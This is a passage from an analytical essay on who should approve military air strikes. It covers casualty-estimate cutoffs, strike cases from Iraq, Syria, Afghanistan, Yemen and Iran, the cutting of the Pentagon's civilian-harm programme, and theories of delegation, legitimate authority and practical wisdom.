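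In 2021, after questions from the Times, Central Command acknowledged that the strike had killed 80 people. It identified 16 as fighters and four as civilians, and said it could not be sure about the other 60. A 2022 review by General Michael Garrett counted 52 dead fighters and four dead civilians, and found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. Both civilian counts depended on how investigators classified people they could see only on video.

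Baghuz is better evidence for approval at a higher level than Hawija or al-Jadida, because officers at a higher headquarters in Qatar had a clearer view than the commander who decided. A call to them might have stopped the attack.

The German colonel Georg Klein had already called a strike defensive to get around the rules in September 2009, two months after McChrystal's directive. He wanted American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, so he told the crews that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although he had no troops nearby. The bombs killed around 100 people, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel.

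These cases suggest that stricter approval rules can lead units to classify more strikes under an exempt category. If a force required generals to review every planned strike, and its units relabelled half of those strikes as self-defence, civilian deaths in reviewed strikes would fall even if the total stayed the same. A fair test therefore has to include the strikes that were not reviewed.

### Did staff adjust estimates to avoid escalation?

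Staff had a motive to keep an estimate at or below the cutoff, since a higher one meant delay and possibly refusal. They also had room to do so, because changing one judgement, such as the share of a house that a bomb would affect, could move the estimate by a casualty or more. Before the Hawija strike, staff had reworked the target to make its estimate acceptable.

Reworking an estimate is improper only if the number falls while the danger to civilians stays the same. The cutoff is meant to encourage staff to find a smaller bomb or a safer hour, and a lower estimate that results from such a change shows that the cutoff has worked.

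Statisticians could look for signs that staff had improperly changed the inputs to keep estimates within the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 10 and a year's records contain 40 strikes with an estimate of 8, 38 with an estimate of 9, 75 with an estimate of 10 and only 5 with an estimate of 11. The cluster at 10 would suggest that staff had aimed for the limit. Researchers could then compare the estimates with the results. If staff had chosen safer weapons, the strikes at 10 should have killed and injured about as many people as predicted. If staff had changed only the inputs, those strikes should have done more harm than predicted, and by a wider margin than the strikes at 8 or 9. Cutoffs also varied between areas and over time, so the cluster should have moved with them.

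The Pentagon probably has much of the necessary data. In a 2015 instruction, the Joint Staff told analysts to save their assumptions in an electronic target folder and asked forces to document even hurried estimates. But the folders are secret, and it is unclear whether they contain earlier versions of an estimate. No public study appears to have run the test, so there is little evidence that staff routinely manipulated the numbers or that they never did.

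### Does delay cost lives?

Critics of higher approval reply that an enemy who escapes during the delay may kill soldiers or civilians the next day, and that no investigation will count those deaths against the officer who hesitated. David Deptula made this complaint about the war on Islamic State. Vetting by national intelligence agencies also takes time, nominally 10 days for a target according to the inspector general's 2021 evaluation, so commanders may skip it.

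On 8 September 2009, insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American trainers at Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan. The trainers called repeatedly for artillery, but officers in a distant operations centre refused or delayed most of the requests, partly out of concern for civilians in the village. Several Afghan soldiers and five Americans died, one of the Americans weeks later. Captain William Swenson, who survived the ambush, complained to investigators that people in an air-conditioned office had second-guessed him.

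The investigators blamed negligent leadership in the operations centre more than McChrystal's directive, which allowed troops to defend themselves. That is a fair reading of the order, but it does not fully answer the critics, because officers who know their superiors will examine every civilian death may apply a rule more strictly than its author intended.

Killing civilians can also lead to more soldiers' deaths later. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Luke Condra and colleagues, 2010) compared records of civilian casualties with later insurgent attacks. It estimated that in an average Afghan district, an incident in which NATO forces killed or injured two civilians led to about six more attacks over the next six weeks. The research organisation CNA (2014) found that American counterterrorism operations became less effective when they killed civilians.

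Nobody has compared the harm caused by waiting for higher-level approval with the civilian harm that such approval might prevent, for the same set of strikes. The case for speed is strongest when troops are under fire, and the rules already exempt them from waiting. It is weaker for a planned attack on a building that will still be there next week. Most of the argument is about fleeting targets, such as a commander passing through a town. In those cases, the harm caused by waiting depends on what the target would have done next, which nobody can know.

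### The closing of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

In 2022, after press investigations into strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted an action plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan contained 133 actions, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research, and placed specialists in the regional commands. The specialists helped map where civilians were and sometimes served as a red team, a group assigned to challenge a plan. They advised commanders, so the programme could reduce harm without changing who approved a strike.

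Hegseth polled the top commanders in early 2025 about cutting the civilian-protection programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation. The options were to cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine commanders chose the first option, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three. Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification".

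In March 2025 officials told staff at the policy office that their office and the centre would close, The Spokesman-Review reported. The centre survived because federal law requires the Pentagon to have one, but it lost many of its staff. The whole programme shrank from almost 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command had said it needed at least nine specialists, but it had one when the war with Iran began. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the centre, told The Intercept (2026) that the centre now had little or no influence on operations.

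The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. Slow hiring and poor guidance from the committee in charge had caused some of the failure before Hegseth's cuts. Still, seven objectives were mostly complete in February 2025. Progress then stopped or reversed, although Hegseth had announced no formal decision on the programme. The Joint Staff disputed several of these criticisms.

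### Yemen and Minab

The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians and injuring 243 in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen that April. The figures come from its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. A strike on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 people, one near Saada killed 68 and one in Sanaa killed five. (The report's text gives 47 deaths and 68 injuries for Saada, but its table reverses them, and only the table matches the totals.) Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. The total excludes everyone killed in the boat strikes, because the Pentagon does not count any of them as civilians.

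On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. Allam reported in March that Iranian health officials put the death toll above 165, most of them children under 12. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) gives more than 150 dead, including 120 children. Early reports on the military's investigation blamed outdated American intelligence, but by August the Pentagon had not released the findings.

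Critics have linked these deaths to both the closing of the programme and the lower approval levels. The two changes happened at almost the same time, so the number of deaths alone cannot separate them. The way each strike went wrong is more informative:

| Possible cause | What would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Lower approval level | A junior officer approved a risk that a senior one would have refused | Neither the approver nor the casualty estimate for Yemen or Minab |
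| Fewer specialists | The command skipped a check that the lost staff used to make | Central Command's warning and its cut from 16 specialists to one |
| Outdated intelligence | The file described the building wrongly | Early reports say this happened at Minab |

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause of the strike on the school in Minab. If the file described the school as a military site, a president reading it could have made the same mistake as a colonel, as Clinton did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Specialists who mapped civilian life around likely targets might have noticed the school, so cuts to their staff are a plausible contributing cause, though nobody has shown that the missing staff would have reviewed this target. Central Command's warning about misidentification carries some weight because it came a year before the strike, but commands usually have reasons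 to defend their own staff.

The strike on Ras Isa in Yemen is different because Ras Isa is a working port, so a strike was likely to endanger workers. The deaths there seem to reflect a decision about how much harm to accept rather than a mistake about the target, and the approver's judgement matters most in such decisions. Without the casualty estimate, it is impossible to tell whether the approver expected 80 deaths or none.

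The programme may partly return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. If Hegseth agreed and did not change the approval levels, researchers could begin to separate the specialists' effect from that of the approval levels. The researchers would need consistent records of each incident, but the Army has stopped funding the database that was meant to hold them.

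## Why assign a decision to someone instead of writing the answer down?

Armed forces could write rules that settle each kind of strike in advance instead of naming someone to approve it. A rule such as "never bomb a garage on an inhabited street" would need no general's approval and cause no delay, but it would sometimes be wrong, for example if rockets in the garage were about to be fired at a school. Parliaments, courts and companies face the same choice, and most of the theory about it was not written with war in mind.

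### Rules, standards and delegates

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, study the strategies people choose in advance to avoid later decisions or make them easier. Their essay, by an American legal scholar and an Israeli philosopher, appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 1999. Their list of eight strategies includes taking small, reversible steps and picking at random, neither of which suits bombing. Four others are common in strike procedures:

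| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Settles nearly every case in advance | Never attack a hospital that is only treating the sick |
| Presumption | Settles the case unless someone shows a strong reason to depart from it | A school stays on the no-strike list unless the enemy uses it for military purposes |
| Standard | Gives a test that someone must apply on the spot | Civilian harm must not be excessive |
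| Delegation | Passes the decision to someone else | A general may approve strikes up to a set casualty estimate |

The essay's examples of a standard include a ban on "excessive" speed, and the proportionality rule uses the same word for civilian harm. The essay also notes that judges refuse to turn "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a figure such as 97 percent, partly because no single number would suit every crime. The same reasoning could explain why the proportionality rule doesn't set a fixed number of deaths.

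Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think rational people try to minimise the effort of deciding plus the harm from mistakes. A rule takes a lot of work to write but little to apply, and it goes wrong in cases its writers did not foresee. Delegation takes less work at the start because the delegate does most of the thinking later.

They argue that delegation is better when a trustworthy delegate is available and nobody can write a good rule with reasonable effort, or a group cannot agree on one. Rules are better when people need to plan around them, or when there are too many decisions to consider one by one. They give the army as an example of an organisation that needs rules, because it has many new and poorly trained people. That argument applies more to a private at a checkpoint than to a general, who is experienced and sees far fewer cases.

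People also delegate to avoid blame. A legislature can pass a vague law and let an agency take the criticism for applying it. People can pass decisions up for the same reason. A colonel may refer a doubtful strike to a general to protect their own career, though they may also do it to protect civilians.

### When is a referral worth the delay?

Suppose a colonel and a general both sometimes decide wrongly about strikes, but the general does so less often. Let *p* be the colonel's chance of deciding wrongly, *q* the general's, *H* the harm from a wrong decision, and *D* the harm from waiting for the general. Measure *H* and *D* in civilian deaths, so that a delay as bad as one death means *D* = 1.

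If the colonel decides, the expected loss is *pH*. If the general decides, it is *qH + D*. The general is the better choice when *qH + D* is smaller than *pH*, which rearranges to:

**(p − q) × H > D**

The colonel should therefore refer the strike when the fall in the chance of error, multiplied by the harm an error would cause, exceeds the harm from delay. If the colonel is wrong 10 percent of the time, the general is wrong 6 percent of the time and the delay causes 0.5 expected deaths, referral lowers the chance of error by 0.04. The colonel should then refer the strike if an error would cause more than 12.5 expected deaths (0.5 ÷ 0.04).

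| Deaths at stake | Expected loss if the colonel decides | Expected loss if the general decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 12.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

These error rates are invented, and small changes in them can move the threshold a lot. If the general were wrong 9 percent of the time, the threshold would rise to 50 deaths. If both officers relied on the same faulty file and were wrong equally often, a referral would never be worth the delay. The threshold depends just as much on the harm from waiting. That harm might be 2 with troops under fire, which would also raise the threshold to 50. It might be only 0.05 for a building that will still be there next week, which would lower the threshold to 1.25.

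The harm can be something other than deaths at the target, since a strike near a border could start a wider war. The formula is also crude because it assumes that wrongly refusing a strike does as much harm as wrongly approving one. It also depends on the true harm at stake, but the staff have only an estimate, which leaves out any civilians the crew has mistaken for fighters.

The calculated threshold is the same whether a wrong decision comes from misapplying a complete rulebook or misjudging a case that no rulebook could cover. Suppose a bank has a written test that correctly sorts good loans from bad ones. Branch managers misapply it 5 percent of the time and head office 3 percent, each referral costs £400, and a mistake loses the whole loan. Referral cuts the error rate by 2 percentage points, so head office should review loans above £400 ÷ 0.02, or £20,000. The bank needs this limit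 even though its rules give the right answer to every application, so a casualty cutoff does not by itself show that combat ethics cannot be codified.

An outcome rule can be compared with the officers in the same way. A rule that was wrong in 20 percent of cases would do worse than the colonel however many lives were at stake. If its error rate were 5 percent, it would do better than both officers, because it causes no delay. An armed force that leaves a decision to a commander may therefore simply believe that its commanders do better than any rule it can currently write. It may also want a person to be accountable for the result.

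### Hard problems and dangerous ones

A general does not make fewer mistakes than a colonel just because of rank. In Garicano's economic model (*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, 2000), people at higher levels know things that people below them do not. The model applies where it is hard to find the person who can solve a problem. Production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the unusual or difficult ones to specialists.

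Garicano and Hubbard's *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* estimates a later version of the model using data on American lawyers, and finds that organising legal work in a hierarchy raised production by at least 30 percent. This is good evidence that hierarchies help experts get more done, but it does not establish that generals judge strikes better than colonels do.

Garicano's model sends up problems that are hard or rare, while strike rules mostly send up those with high stakes. If a brigade commander may approve only strikes with an estimate of zero, the two approaches can disagree:

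| Strike | Who decides in Garicano's model | Who decides under the casualty limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets in an isolated barn, clearly visible | Brigade commander | Brigade commander |
| Blurred video of three men in open country who may be fighters | General | Brigade commander |
| A missile battery about to fire on a city, with four civilians beside it | Brigade commander | General |
| A crowded ministry that may or may not house a command post | General | General |

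The second strike is the worrying one because the brigade commander still needs positive identification, but the casualty limit does not require anyone more senior to look at the video.

The threshold formula includes both difficulty and stakes. Difficulty matters if it widens the gap between the two officers' error rates, and the stakes are the harm multiplied by those rates. Armed forces probably rely on stakes because staff can compare an estimate of harm with a limit, but have no such measure of difficulty. Workers in Garicano's model also have to recognise when they can't solve a problem, and a crew that confidently mistakes civilians for fighters wouldn't recognise this. A rule that referred every strike on which the crew and the analysts disagreed would catch some of the hard cases, but not those in which everyone made the same mistake.

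### Who really decides?

Even when a strike goes to the general for approval, the colonel may be the one who decides it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, top executives often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions propose.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate studies the options and recommends one. The superior tries to study them too, but doesn't always succeed. An informed superior chooses the option that he or she prefers. An uninformed one accepts the recommendation for fear of picking something worse. If *E* is the chance that the superior is informed and *e* the chance that the subordinate is, the subordinate in effect decides this share of cases:

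**(1 − E) × e**

If the general is informed 30 percent of the time and the colonel 80 percent, the colonel in effect decides 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent of cases. The general really decides 30 percent. In the other 14 percent neither knows enough, and in the model nothing goes ahead. The colonel's share grows as the general gets busier:

| General is informed | General really decides | Colonel really decides | Neither knows enough |
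|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 18% |

Aghion and Tirole also find that superiors investigate less when time is short, and may approve without checking if they trust the subordinate enough. A very low casualty cutoff could therefore fail to shift decisions from the colonel to the general. The general would receive too many strikes to give most of them more than a glance before signing, so the colonel would in effect still decide them, and approval would take longer.

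Making the general study more files also has a drawback, because subordinates in the model put in less effort when they expect their superior to overrule them. In a simple version, the colonel's chance of being informed is proportional to the chance that the general is uninformed. If the general's chance of being informed rose from 30 to 60 percent, the colonel's would fall from 80 to about 46 percent, and the chance that at least one of them knew enough would drop from 86 to 78 percent. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because this leaves subordinates room for initiative. That advice is doubtful for strikes, where initiative can mean proposing more attacks, and where analysts have orders to study a target regardless of who makes the final decision.

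Another assumption of the model is that following a recommendation is, on average, better than doing nothing. A general who fears killing a family more than missing a target could refuse any strike there was no time to study. Aghion and Tirole discuss a variant in which one option would harm the superior, who can withhold approval until the subordinate provides information ruling out that option. A busy general could similarly approve nothing until the staff had shown that the coordinates did not match any entry on the no-strike list. Checking this would take much less time than reading the whole file.

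Records of approvals and refusals are a poor guide to who really decides. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. Rumsfeld approved every high-casualty strike proposed to him in 2003. He may have had formal authority without much real authority, or his commanders may have proposed only strikes they expected him to approve.

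Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that formal authority always stays at the top, because a boss can overturn whatever a subordinate decides. Companies can therefore let managers act first and reverse their worst decisions afterwards. A general can withdraw a colonel's authority, but cannot reverse a strike after the bomb has landed.

### Whose duty is it to take precautions?

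Treaties on the law of armed conflict also have to specify who must take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I assigns its most detailed duties, which cover precautions and proportionality, to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The article names planners as well as deciders, so it covers people who shape a strike without formal authority over it. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that there are as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain. Intelligence services answer for unreliable information, and commanders answer for a wrong decision if they had reliable intelligence but acted incompetently, negligently or in bad faith. The duties also apply to a subordinate who is given the decision, so if the general let a captain decide on the garage, the captain would have to take the precautions.

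When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that these duties, set out in the second paragraph of Article 57, bound only commanders at the battalion or group level or above. A battalion typically has several hundred soldiers, so the captain would have been exempt. According to Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, Switzerland thought the wording could burden junior officers with heavy responsibilities that normally belonged to senior ones.

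This concern has some merit, because a captain under fire has few ways to verify a target. But Article 57 already allows for that by requiring only what is feasible. Gaudreau feared that the declaration greatly reduced the number of people the article covered. She cites the official commentary on the protocol, which reports that most delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat. Junior officers may have to make grave decisions about civilians there, and the commentary's solution was for the high command to train them properly. Other parts of the protocol still barred Swiss captains from attacking civilians, but the declaration could have left nobody with the specific duty to check a target that a captain had chosen alone. Switzerland withdrew the declaration in June 2005.

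Article 56 of the protocol protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations from most attacks because destroying them could release floods or radiation. In a 2002 statement, included in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, Britain declined to promise these sites absolute protection. It undertook instead to take all due precautions, and to attack the sites directly "only on authorisation at a high level of command".

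In the same statement, Britain claimed a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on civilians with measures that the protocol otherwise forbids. It would first give a formal warning, and only the highest level of government could make the decision. In both cases Britain loosened a rule about what is allowed and added a rule about who decides. The safety of a family living below an enemy dam would then depend partly on the judgement of a senior British officer.

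## Must an accountable official make the decision?

Some philosophers and lawyers think the decision to strike may belong to a general or a minister because of the office that person holds, even if a colonel is no more likely to misjudge the strike and would decide sooner. Criminal justice works this way. A retired judge who reads about a burglary may know what sentence the burglar deserves, perhaps better than the judge in the case, but has no right to impose it.

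The idea is harder to defend in war. Parry (2017), in *Legitimate authority and the ethics of war*, points out that most conditions for a just war, such as proportionality, have clear counterparts in the morality between individuals. A condition about who may use force can look mysterious by comparison. If a strike would save a city while doing little harm, it isn't obvious why it should matter what office the approver holds.

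### Democratic authorisation

One answer is that voters should be able to remove whoever kills in their name. Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, offers a theory that supports this in *The Privatized State* (2020), which draws on Kant. *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh 2026) reviews the book at length. Cordelli argues that only a shared democratic process, not one person's private judgement, can settle another person's rights. She rejects rule by a benevolent dictator, or even by people chosen by lottery, because she holds that citizens must take an active part in shaping the rules they live under.

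Lazar argues in *Authorization and the Morality of War* (2016) that authorisation also affects whether a war is proportionate. Fighting without the community's authorisation is itself a moral reason against the war. Authorisation gives those who fight the community's reasons for fighting. Some wars could therefore be proportionate if a democracy fought them and disproportionate if anyone else did.

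American voters can remove only one person in the approval chain, the president, and a second-term president cannot run again. Taken strictly, the argument would send every strike to the White House, which could not handle them all. A looser version is more plausible, in which a colonel acts with democratic authority by staying within set limits, because elected leaders choose the commanders, set those limits and can take the authority back. This version requires elected leaders to set the limits but not to approve any particular strike.

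It does give them a reason not to delegate so much that they lose track of what their forces are doing. Cordelli similarly argues that a single private contract may do no harm, but a government that contracts out enough of its work loses the knowledge it needs to supervise the rest. A president who delegated every strike would face a milder version of this problem, because generals still have to obey orders.

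### Standing to act for the state

The Israeli legal scholars Dorfman and Harel argue in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013) that a state should not hire mercenaries even if they fight as well as soldiers. They hold that the use of force in war is justified because a political community is fighting for its own public good, so the force must be the community's own act. It is the community's act only if the person using force defers to the community's judgement instead of following his own. A mercenary may do exactly what the state ordered, but in their view he does so without deferring to the community's judgement, so the killing is his own act.

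Orders in war leave many decisions open, and nobody can consult the public before every shot. As Volokh explains, Dorfman and Harel think officials can still defer to the public if they belong to a group that works out together what the public interest requires, and if politicians can step in and guide that group. An army under civilian control fits this description well.

*The wrong of mercenarism* (Cordelli 2023) builds on an earlier distinction between acts *of* the state and acts *for* it. If a robber attacks you and you ask a bystander to kill him, the killing is the bystander's act, even though you requested it. A soldier is different because the chain of command guides and controls what he does, so his decisions carry out his superiors' intentions. Cordelli calls soldiers "extended agents" of the state. In her view, a mercenary has no valid permission to use force on the state's behalf,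 so he dominates the people he attacks by subjecting them to his arbitrary will.

Soldiers kill on their own judgement every day under general orders. Cordelli accepts this and says they can use significant discretion on the battlefield while still acting as the state. On this view, a private at a checkpoint has the same standing as a general. Her argument distinguishes soldiers from contractors but doesn't distinguish senior officers from junior ones. It depends on soldiers having to stay when death is likely, which a private person cannot validly promise to do. She therefore exempts contractors in low-risk combat jobs, such as operating drones.

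According to Volokh, Dorfman and Harel's argument covers wars that a state fights for its own legitimate interests, such as self-defence, but not humanitarian interventions, whose aims do not depend on who pursues them. If Kosovo was a humanitarian war, the argument does not support a special claim by Clinton and Chirac to approve its targets.

Standing may still matter once orders have reserved a decision for a particular officer. On Dorfman and Harel's theory, a soldier's act is the state's because the state's guidance governs it. The members of the strike cell Talon Anvil were soldiers, but they evaded that guidance by relabelling their strikes as self-defence. A colonel who knowingly approves a strike reserved for the general evades it too. This explains why officers should respect an approval limit, but it doesn't help set the number.

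Volokh doubts that officials can act in the public's name at all, because citizens disagree too much for anyone to defer to all of them. Even a friend who buys you a present to suit your tastes is making his own choice, and you are its author only if you would have chosen the same thing. Volokh also notes that Dorfman and Harel accept independent election committees, which are deliberately kept free of politicians' direction. If those bodies can act for the public without political guidance, Dorfman and Harel need to explain why other bodies cannot. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, argues that policymaking by officials raises legitimacy problems similar to those she finds in privatisation.

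These objections make it hard to believe that each strike is the citizens' own act. They are weaker against the more modest claim that a government should control the killing done on its behalf and accept responsibility for it. The late legal philosopher John Gardner, quoted in Jotwell, gave a practical reason for a similar claim. He thought it too narrow to compare officials with contractors one task at a time, because privatisation could gradually move a whole political system away from democratic oversight. Delegating strikes might do similar damage if ministers stopped treating civilian deaths as their concern, and no single strike would reveal it.

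### Reasons for the people at risk

Another argument starts from the interests of the people a strike could harm, such as the family next door to the garage. *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) describes modern war as states exercising executive power over individuals. It concludes that basic principles of administrative law should apply, above all the duty to exercise proper discretion. An official deciding whether to demolish a house should consider that particular house and its occupants, and on this view a commander deciding whether to bomb one should do at least the same.

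Telling the family that the strike was lawful would not fully answer their questions. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) stresses that the law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it. Someone chose to attack, and the family could ask why that person did not wait until they had left for Friday prayers.

Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, disputes Lieblich and Benvenisti's view that soldiers in combat must constantly exercise this kind of discretion. The objection is persuasive for a private returning fire, who has no time to deliberate, but less so for a commander who has had hours to study the target's file.

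Whoever weighed the reasons for a strike can best explain it, and that may be the colonel. A defence secretary who glanced at the file and signed it could tell the family little. But the colonel could not explain why the casualty cutoff was 10 instead of 5, or order the release of the video. Answerability therefore seems to require at least two people, an approver who studied the strike and a senior official who can defend the policy behind it. It doesn't require the senior official to approve the strike.

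### Why treat some strikes differently?

None of these arguments implies that a senior official must decide on every use of force. If some strikes still need a senior official's decision, something must distinguish them from the shots soldiers fire on their own judgement.

A cutoff based on expected deaths applies to each strike separately, however many people a series of smaller strikes may kill. If the number of deaths is the reason to require an official's approval, officials should also have to approve the expected total for a campaign. Israel briefly had a rare limit on cumulative harm, a cap of 500 endangered civilians a day.

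A better reason is that the harm is foreseen. A general who approves a strike with an estimate of 4 civilian casualties accepts beforehand that people he believes to be innocent will probably be hurt, whereas a soldier who fires at an attacker may hit a bystander he never saw. Suppose an engineer can save a town from a rising river by flooding a village. The engineer may know the best answer, but most people would want the government to decide which innocent people will be harmed. That reasoning applies to one expected death as much as to ten, so it cannot justify a particular cutoff. A cutoff above zero is a compromise, made because senior officials have limited time.

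An officer who has time to deliberate has no excuse for not asking a higher authority. Cordelli follows other Kantians in holding that private people may defend themselves by force only when public authorities are unavailable. Rocheleau, a philosopher writing about the decision to go to war, takes a similar view of institutions. He wants the UN Security Council to regulate the use of force and would let lower authorities act if higher ones fail to, but each step down needs a justification. Applied to single strikes, this view would let a captain under fire decide alone, but a colonel who wanted to approve a strike on a building that will still be there next week would have to justify not referring the decision upward.

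Political consequences are a separate reason for an accountable official to decide, and the one that best fits democratic authorisation. A strike that draws in a neighbouring country commits every citizen to a larger war, so elected officials have a strong claim to make the decision. This reason works less well for civilian deaths, because they matter just as much if nobody hears of them, but the political reaction may depend on whether anyone filmed them or which country the victims came from.

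### The people who never voted

The family next door to the garage did not elect the general's government and cannot vote it out, so democratic authorisation gives them no say, however senior the approver. In the doctoral thesis *War and Privatization*, Feldman (2011) objects to imposing considerable risks on people who had no say in authorising a war, particularly fellow countrymen. The emphasis on countrymen makes this objection a better fit for people whom a private militia in their own country drags into a war than for foreigners being bombed.

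Defenders of authorisation can reply that it only determines who on the attacking side may act on the reasons for a strike, and isn't meant to give permission on the family's behalf. Whether anyone may put the family at risk depends on those reasons and on the law of war. This reply is sound, but defenders who make it concede that the official's democratic mandate gives the family no reason to accept the risk.

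Cordelli could say that the family is worse off under a mercenary's arbitrary will than under a lawful official's. The family might see little difference, since it can't remove either. Asking the host government for consent, as American officials did in Yemen and Somalia, gives local people a little influence if that government represents them. Answerability deals with the objection best, because the duty that Lieblich and Benvenisti describe comes from the power a state uses over people, whether or not they can vote. In practice, though, a foreign family has few ways to make a general explain his decision.

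### Can officials answer for secret decisions?

Voters can't punish an official for a strike they never hear about, or judge a casualty cutoff that the government keeps secret. Dorfman and Harel think citizens share some responsibility, though not legal guilt, for what officials do in their name. In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), they warn that privatisation weakens this responsibility by cutting citizens off from decisions. Secrecy inside government can do the same. Cordelli worries that contracting out makes abuses harder to detect, and a classified approval chain has that effect too.

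Different facts need secrecy for different lengths of time. A target's location has to stay secret until the attack, and an informant's name may have to stay secret for decades. Neither need is a reason to hide who may approve a strike. Obama announced his near-certainty standard, so voters could judge the policy without seeing the target files. Legislators with security clearances can examine individual strikes in private, if the government gives them the orders and the video.

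This reply shows that accountability is possible, but governments often withhold more than it justifies, as with the Pentagon's deleted answer to Senator Kerry about the casualty threshold. If neither voters nor legislators can learn who approved a strike, approval by an elected leader adds no democratic accountability, though the leader may still review the proposed strike carefully.

### Being entitled to decide

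If one of these arguments succeeds, only an accountable official may approve a strike likely to kill many civilians. That would establish who may decide, but not whether the decision is hard to codify. In England, for example, only a judge may sentence a murderer, even though the law already requires a life sentence. In contrast, anyone may decide whether a friend needs comfort or blunt advice, but it is hard to write rules for that decision.

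If philosophers wrote a complete rulebook for proportionality, Dorfman and Harel would still want a public official to apply it. Whether a machine could have the necessary standing is a further question. On Lazar's view, the right answer could depend partly on who had authorised the fighting, and it would be easy to add a rule that accounts for this.

Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument comes closest to linking the two issues. If people at risk are entitled to have someone consider their particular case, using a rule that settled every strike in advance would wrong them, even if the rule always gave the right answer. This is a reason not to rely on such a rule, but it doesn't show whether anyone could write one.

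## Do experienced commanders see what rules miss?

Some philosophers doubt that rules could settle every strike decision, because they think a good decision depends on seeing what the particular situation calls for. Aristotle called this ability *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. He compared ethical decisions to medicine and navigation, where general advice helps but the doctor or helmsman still has to judge what suits the occasion. He thought a teenager could be brilliant at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular cases, which takes years of experience to acquire.

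Practical wisdom also settles conflicts between virtues. A commander's loyalty to the troops may favour a strike, while compassion for people living next to the target counts against it. *Phronesis* (2023), from the Jubilee Centre, a British research centre on character, explains that Aristotle gave no single moral virtue authority over the others, so practical wisdom has to mediate. But he gave no detailed account of how it works and even less practical guidance on teaching it, so he offers little help to an army that wants to train wise officers.

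### McDowell and Hursthouse

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argues that no set of rules captures what a good person knows. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. But indulging someone's feelings is sometimes wrong, for instance when another person's rights are at stake. A truly kind person must therefore also notice questions of fairness and, by the same reasoning, everything else that matters morally. McDowell concludes that the virtues are all parts of one complex sensitivity to what situations require.

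McDowell thinks nobody could write down everything this sensitivity detects. He thinks that however subtle the code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, even to an author who had not changed his mind. He asserts this more than he proves it, saying that it should be plain to "an unprejudiced eye". He argues at greater length against the assumption that makes people resist it, that judgement can be consistent only if it follows a formula.

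McDowell takes his example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 gets every answer right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. Nothing in his earlier answers ruled this out. Even a simple formula works only because people share a sense of what counts as carrying on in the same way. McDowell reasons that if arithmetic depends on that shared sense, moral judgement is no less rational for depending on it openly. This is a good reply to the claim that judgement without a formula must be arbitrary, but it shows only that such judgement can be consistent, not that any particular commander's judgement is consistent.

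The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse developed a similar view in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She argues that an action is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. She accepts that virtue ethics has rules, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is cruel". But she denies that ethics could be a code that anyone could apply correctly, regardless of character, because recognising what is cruel takes some moral understanding. She notes that there are child prodigies in mathematics but hardly any in morals.

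One objection is that if two situations are alike in every relevant fact, the same action must be right in both, so some rule always covers the case. *Virtues and rules* suggests that the dispute is then only about how detailed the rules are. That may be true, but a rule as detailed as the case itself would not help a brigade commander, who would still have to recognise when it applied.

### The school next door

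Suppose the garage full of rockets stands beside a school. It is Saturday, the school is shut and the staff estimate no casualties, so the brigade commander may approve the attack. Then the drone crew see two women carrying mattresses into the school. A wise commander would realise that families may be sheltering there, and wait. The staff could add a rule about mattresses, but next time the clue might be cooking smoke or shoes by the door. A broader rule, "look for signs that people are living there", covers all of these, but someone still has to recognise the signs.

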